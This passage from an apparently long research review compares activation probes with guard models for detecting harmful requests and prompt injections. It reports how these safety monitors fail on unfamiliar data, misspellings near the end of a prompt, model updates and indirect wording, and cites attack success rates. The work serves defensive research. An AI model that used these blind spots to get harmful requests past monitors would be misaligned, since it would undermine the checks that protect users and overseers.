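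The labels give the probe an advantage here too. A language model produced them by answering a long series of questions about each passage, and the researchers used the same procedure for the training and test data. The probe could therefore learn patterns in how that procedure assigns labels, while Kimi K3 had to judge each passage in a single step from a written policy. On separate requests from a public test, where the probe had no such advantage, all the language models did better than the probe at low false-positive rates. They also raised fewer false alarms on 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of these sessions and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%.

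The researchers varied how openly users asked for harmful help, but they didn't use matched pairs of requests with the same intent. A probe trained only on direct requests did nearly as well on adversarial requests as one trained on adversarial requests (0.910 and 0.917 on the same scale). One automated system generated all these sessions, so this is limited evidence of how probes handle unfamiliar styles. The source of the training data mattered much more than whether the requests were direct or adversarial. On real and purchased data, a probe trained only on the generated sessions scored 0.698, while one trained on a mixture of sources scored 0.836.

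In one example that does involve framing, a user presents the destruction of a company's billing records as routine "offboarding", the clean-up after a customer or service leaves. The probe flagged both the request and the agent's response, while Kimi K3 scored both below its thresholds. The researchers selected this case to illustrate the probe's strengths, so it doesn't show how often the probe detects harm behind such a pretext.

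The probe adds a small computing overhead. With 64 simultaneous users, running it on the same processors as Beam reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first word from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the output loss to 0.6%.

An outside automated attacker also made 15,507 attempts on Beam without the probe, and 1,282 of them (8.27%) succeeded. When the researchers replayed the successful attacks, the probe flagged 1,195 of them by the end of the reply. The 87 it missed are 0.56% of all attempts and include at least one success for 16 of the 88 harmful goals. But the attacker could not adapt to the probe because it had never faced it. In Google's test, feedback from a probe did not help the attacker, but Reflection AI's researchers did not test this on their own probe.

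## Tests of whether probes read harm or wording

A probe that has only learned which wording accompanied harm in its training examples may fail when the same harm is expressed in a different tone, because the wording changes too. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes respond mainly to wording.

### Probes that fail on new datasets

Wang and colleagues trained probes on seven open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, ranging from 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on up to 500 harmless prompts from one collection and up to 500 harmful prompts from another, using the model's last-layer activations at the last token of each prompt.

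The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the two collections used to train them. The researchers then tested some of the probes on collections not used in their training. These probes had been trained on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and one of two sets of harmful prompts, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the range across the seven models.

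| Test prompts | Trained with BeaverTailsEval | Trained with ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar collections, classified correctly | 99.2–100% | 98.8–99.4% |
| HarmBench (harmful), caught | 10.5–30.5% | 0–7.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful), caught | 12.1–43.4% | 0.4–15.2% |
| Dolly (harmless), wrongly flagged | 12.4–20.8% | 4.8–11.0% |

Some of these probes did worse than random flagging. The probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions on Llama 3.1 70B flagged 5.4% of the harmless Dolly prompts but at most 0.5% of the harmful prompts in either new set. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain this, because the probe flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones.

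Grammar may be part of the explanation. Alpaca contains mostly instructions, while ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, so a probe could tell them apart by treating questions as harmful. It would then miss harmful requests in AdvBench, most of which are commands, and flag some of Dolly's innocent questions. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but their later experiments also suggest that sentence form plays a role.

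### Word counts and harmless copies of harmful prompts

Wang and colleagues compared the probes with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that counts words or short phrases and reads no activations. For single words, its score is

score = log(P(harmful) / P(harmless)) + Σ n_w log(P(w | harmful) / P(w | harmless))

where n_w is the number of times word w appears in the prompt. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts are equally common, "bomb" is 50 times as frequent in harmful ones, and "how" is three times as frequent. If the other words are neutral, "How to make a bomb" scores log 50 + log 3 ≈ 5.0. A positive score means harmful.

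On familiar data, this method was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%. The researchers take this as a sign that probes may rely on similar surface patterns. But the result shows only that words are enough to sort these prompts. A probe could sort them equally well using something other than the words. If every harmful prompt in a collection has both an alarming word and a harmful aim, no test on that collection can show which of the two a probe uses.

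To separate harm from wording, their next experiment used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the sentence form, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on three models flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. This is much better evidence that sentence form influences the probes.

The test is still unusual because GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that look or sound like the originals, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". A model may represent such a phrase as a misspelling of the original, which would make flagging it less of a mistake. The training data also contained no hard negatives, harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones, so training did little to teach the probes that a prompt in this form could be innocent.

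When GPT-4o reworded the harmless copies, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100% of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the original sentence form had caused the false alarms. Form evidently matters, but they didn't reword the harmful prompts in the same way. A probe that passes anything in an unfamiliar form would also score well on this test. These probes could plausibly be doing that, given the failures on HarmBench and AdvBench.

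The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which use alarming words in innocent ways (for example, "How to kill a Python process"). Most of the probes in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) raised similar false alarms, flagging requests for advice on how to progress in Plague Inc., a game in which the player spreads a disease.

The models did far better than the probes when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was safe. Three small models classified 96.5% to 100% of the original prompts correctly, including those in HarmBench and AdvBench. A model can therefore recognize that these prompts are harmful, even though the probes failed to. But the question gives the model a task that it doesn't have when it only reads a prompt, so the activations that the probes read may not contain the answer. The researchers report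 this test only for the original prompts, so we can't tell whether the models would have classified the harmless copies as safe.

### More varied training data

Wang and colleagues also tested other layers, because the last layer mainly prepares the model's next word, so its last token may be a poor place to look. Probes on the middle layer caught 32% to 46% of AdvBench, compared with 34% to 43% for the last layer. Replacing the classifier with logistic regression or a small neural network didn't help with the harmless copies. Models without assistant training gave similar results on AdvBench.

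But all these checks used the same narrow kind of training data. Even a probe on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text, was 94% to 98% accurate on familiar prompts. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) found that probes on early to middle layers are best at separating harmful prompts from obviously harmless ones, but that much later layers work best when the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. Comparing layers on only easy examples may therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong one.

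*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used far more varied data, with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. For each dataset, Fomin trained a probe on the other 17 and tested it on the one left out. Some of the probes read the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of the user's message, as Wang and colleagues' did, so the results are roughly comparable.

| Training data | AdvBench caught | HarmBench caught | Dolly wrongly flagged |
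|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions | 15.2% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval | 41.7% | 29.0% | 14.0% |
| Fomin's datasets, except the one tested | 90.8% | 42.8% | 0.4% |

Larger and more varied training data removed most of the failure on AdvBench, so that failure is not inherent in probes. But the probe still missed more than half of HarmBench. Applying the probe to a slightly later token raised its catch rate on HarmBench to 65% but worsened results on some other datasets.

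Across all datasets, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same sources and 0.912 when they didn't. The style of a dataset probably explains part of this gap. A classifier trained to name the dataset a prompt came from was right 89.1% of the time, and several of the datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising that a prompt came from one of them is enough to label it correctly. When Fomin removed the directions in the activations that best identified the datasets, accuracy on new datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, so the signs of style and harm seem to overlap.

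Fomin also compared the probe with Llama Guard at similar false-positive rates (3.7% for the probe and 3.0% for Llama Guard). Llama Guard caught 97.4% of the plain harmful requests and the probe 64.7%, but the probe caught 59.5% of the jailbreaks and Llama Guard 28.9%. Fomin withheld each test dataset from the probe but couldn't do the same for Llama Guard, so Llama Guard's result on plain requests may be inflated.

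Adding hard negatives to the training data can reduce false alarms, but it can also make a classifier miss more attacks. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* studies prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text an AI agent will read. Its classifier was given copies of the same text without the injection as harmless examples. False alarms on such copies fell from 59% to 17%. In applications the classifier had not seen, false alarms fell from 39% to 6%, but the share of plain attacks it caught also fell, from 89% to 58%.

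Without such controls, a probe can look much more capable than it is. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a probe that separated injected prompts from clean ones almost perfectly. When it had to separate real injections from scrambled versions, its AUC was 0.489, no better than guessing.

### Ordinary typing mistakes

A misspelling changes the wording of a request but rarely its meaning. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found that a typo hardly changed the length of a token's activation vector but turned it by 43° to 56° on average in three model families. A 50° turn moves the end of the vector by 2 × sin(25°) ≈ 0.85 times its length. The effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

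A probe that reads only the last token is vulnerable to mistakes near the end of a message. Changing an average of 3.3 characters, mostly near the end, reduced the share of malicious prompts such a probe caught from 97.4% to 85.4%, at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless ones. Its AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. A language model judged that the chatbots still interpreted the request the same way in 94.6% of the pairs it compared, although some of those prompts had much heavier errors.

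The weakness came from which token the probe reads, and a more complex classifier on the same token did no better. Attention probes and probes that use the maximum over all tokens lost only about half a point. When David and colleagues put a typo in every second word, these probes lost about four points, while a probe that weights all tokens equally lost 17.

They also repaired the last-token probe by adding about 30 tokens of fixed text after the user's message, reading the activations at the end of that text, and discarding it before the model replied. After retraining with this change, the probe caught 98.7% of the misspelled malicious prompts.

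Unfamiliar data lowered detection more than typos did. On datasets left out of training, the last-token probe caught only 38.9% of malicious prompts at the same false-positive rate, even without typos. The added text raised this to 47.2%.

### New attack methods and updated models

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 jailbreak methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict which attempts would succeed. For methods in the training data, the best probes were more than 80% accurate on three of the five models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. For methods left out, average accuracy was usually below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing.

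Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of a prompt, which would make it hard to predict whether a new kind of jailbreak will succeed. But every prompt in the study contains a harmful request, so the study, like the poetry experiment with attention patterns, is only indirect evidence about detecting harm.

Probes can also stop working when the operator updates the chatbot. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four tasks on two small open models, changed the models in twelve ways, and retested the original probes. Storing a model's weights with less precision to save memory lowered AUC by 0.05 or more for only 1% to 3% of probes, depending on the method. Further training did so for 43% to 54% of probes.

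The share of probes with such a loss also varied widely by task. Across all the updates, it was 57% for probes that detect personal information, 36% for those that detect harmful prompts, and 8% for those that separate unsafe requests from safe look-alikes. For harmful prompts, the typical probe's detection rate fell by 10 percentage points at a 1% false-positive rate.

After an update, the information was usually still in the activations but in a different direction. Retraining the probes recovered most of the lost performance, and in a targeted test Duan repaired all 111 cases without new labels by realigning the new activations with the old ones. A separate guard model doesn't have this problem because it reads only text, although an update can change which requests the chatbot answers.

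### High AUCs that don't produce useful alarms

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, examined probes on four tasks, with thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5% or 10%. On one task, recognising high-stakes conversations, a monitor that combined activations with word features had an AUC of 0.957. At the 5% setting, it caught 64.2% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 37.8% for word features alone.

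The threshold was stricter than it needed to be, because only 0.7% of the harmless cases triggered an alarm. A small set of harmless examples forces this kind of caution. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among n harmless cases. The chance that the true false-positive rate is still above 5% can be as high as 0.95ⁿ. To keep that chance below 5%, the operator needs

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.95) ≈ 58.4

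or at least 59 independent cases. Gao had 69 for this task but only 23 for another, where no threshold could meet the requirement.

In tests on agents that had read a prompt injection, one probe ranked the agents' individual attempts with an AUC of 0.922, but at the 5% false-positive setting it raised no alarm in any of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Each case could include up to ten attempts, and if errors are independent, a 5% false-positive rate per attempt becomes 40% over ten safe attempts. Keeping the rate at 5% for a whole case therefore requires a much higher threshold. The 38 cases were also slightly below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance.

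Gao still found that activations improved detection on two of the four tasks, including the one with high-stakes conversations. But another agent probe raised false alarms in 18.7% of cases, although its threshold was meant to allow only 10%. Even a carefully chosen threshold may therefore not keep false alarms at the intended rate on new data.

### The same request in indirect, direct and blunt wording

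*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing guard models and probes when only the manner of a request changes. Karne took 647 harmful requests from public collections and used a language model to write three versions of each. The indirect version implies its aim, often through a hypothetical or a story. The direct version states the aim plainly, and the blunt version adds charged words or openly malicious intent. Two people checked 100 sets. One judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% of the sets, and the other judged that they did in every set.

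Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 340 of the indirect requests at least once in eight tries, but 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. Karne ran four guard models and three activation monitors on the same requests, setting each threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary harmless prompts. One of the monitors, Latent Guard, compares a prompt with average activations, much as Klerings and colleagues did.

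| Monitor | Indirect, flagged | Direct, flagged | Blunt, flagged | Indirect and answered by Gemma, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 40% | 89% | 99% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% | 24% |

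Every monitor flagged fewer requests as the wording became softer. Across all the indirect requests, the activation monitors did better than the weaker guard models but worse than the stronger ones. On the indirect requests that Gemma answered, where a separate safeguard is most needed, the activation monitors did worse than every guard model except Llama Guard 3.

A likely reason is that the activation monitors depend on how Gemma processes the request. Karne measured a direction in Gemma's activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Among the 284 requests that Gemma answered only in their indirect form, the indirect version was 2.35 standard deviations lower along this direction than the direct one. In the cases where softer wording gets past Gemma's refusals, it also seems to weaken the signal that a probe needs.

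Karne trained the two probes on only 3,000 prompts, far fewer than developers typically use for a guard model, so better probes are possible. Combining these probes with guard models didn't help much either. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153 of these softer versions. When Karne added the attention probe and kept the total false-positive rate at 1%, the pair missed 201. Anthropic got better results from combining a probe with a text classifier, but it trained both for a narrower set of dangers.

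Guard models also respond to wording. Karne computed the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations for blunt and indirect requests, then added it to the activations for indirect requests that Gemma had answered. The share of these requests flagged rose from 26% to 100%, though their text was unchanged. Adding a difference computed only from harmless prompts raised the share to 96%, so a signal for blunt wording can trigger this guard model even when it contains no information about harm.

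Training can reduce the problem, but both harmful and harmless examples need to appear in every wording, or the classifier can use the wording itself as a clue. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, and it then caught 98% of the indirect requests that Gemma had answered in a separate test set. But it also flagged 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording, up from 0.6%. When the harmless training examples also came in all three wordings, it caught 89% of the harmful requests and flagged 1.1% of the harmless prompts.

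Hard negatives can create such a clue. In another version, Karne trained the guard model on harmful requests in their original wording and on harmless look-alikes, most of them worded indirectly. The retrained model caught only 3.5% of the answered indirect requests, probably because it had learned to treat indirect wording as safe. Karne didn't retrain the probes, so it is unknown whether varied wording would help them as much.

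The study varies how explicit the prompts are, and often their framing, but not their emotional tone. It also reports results on harmless indirect prompts for guard models but not for probes. No published study appears to have put the same harmful requests into several tones, added harmless requests in those tones, and run both a guard model and a probe on all of them. Miao and colleagues measured how distress shifts a model's activations for harmless and harmful requests, but didn't compare the result with a guard model.
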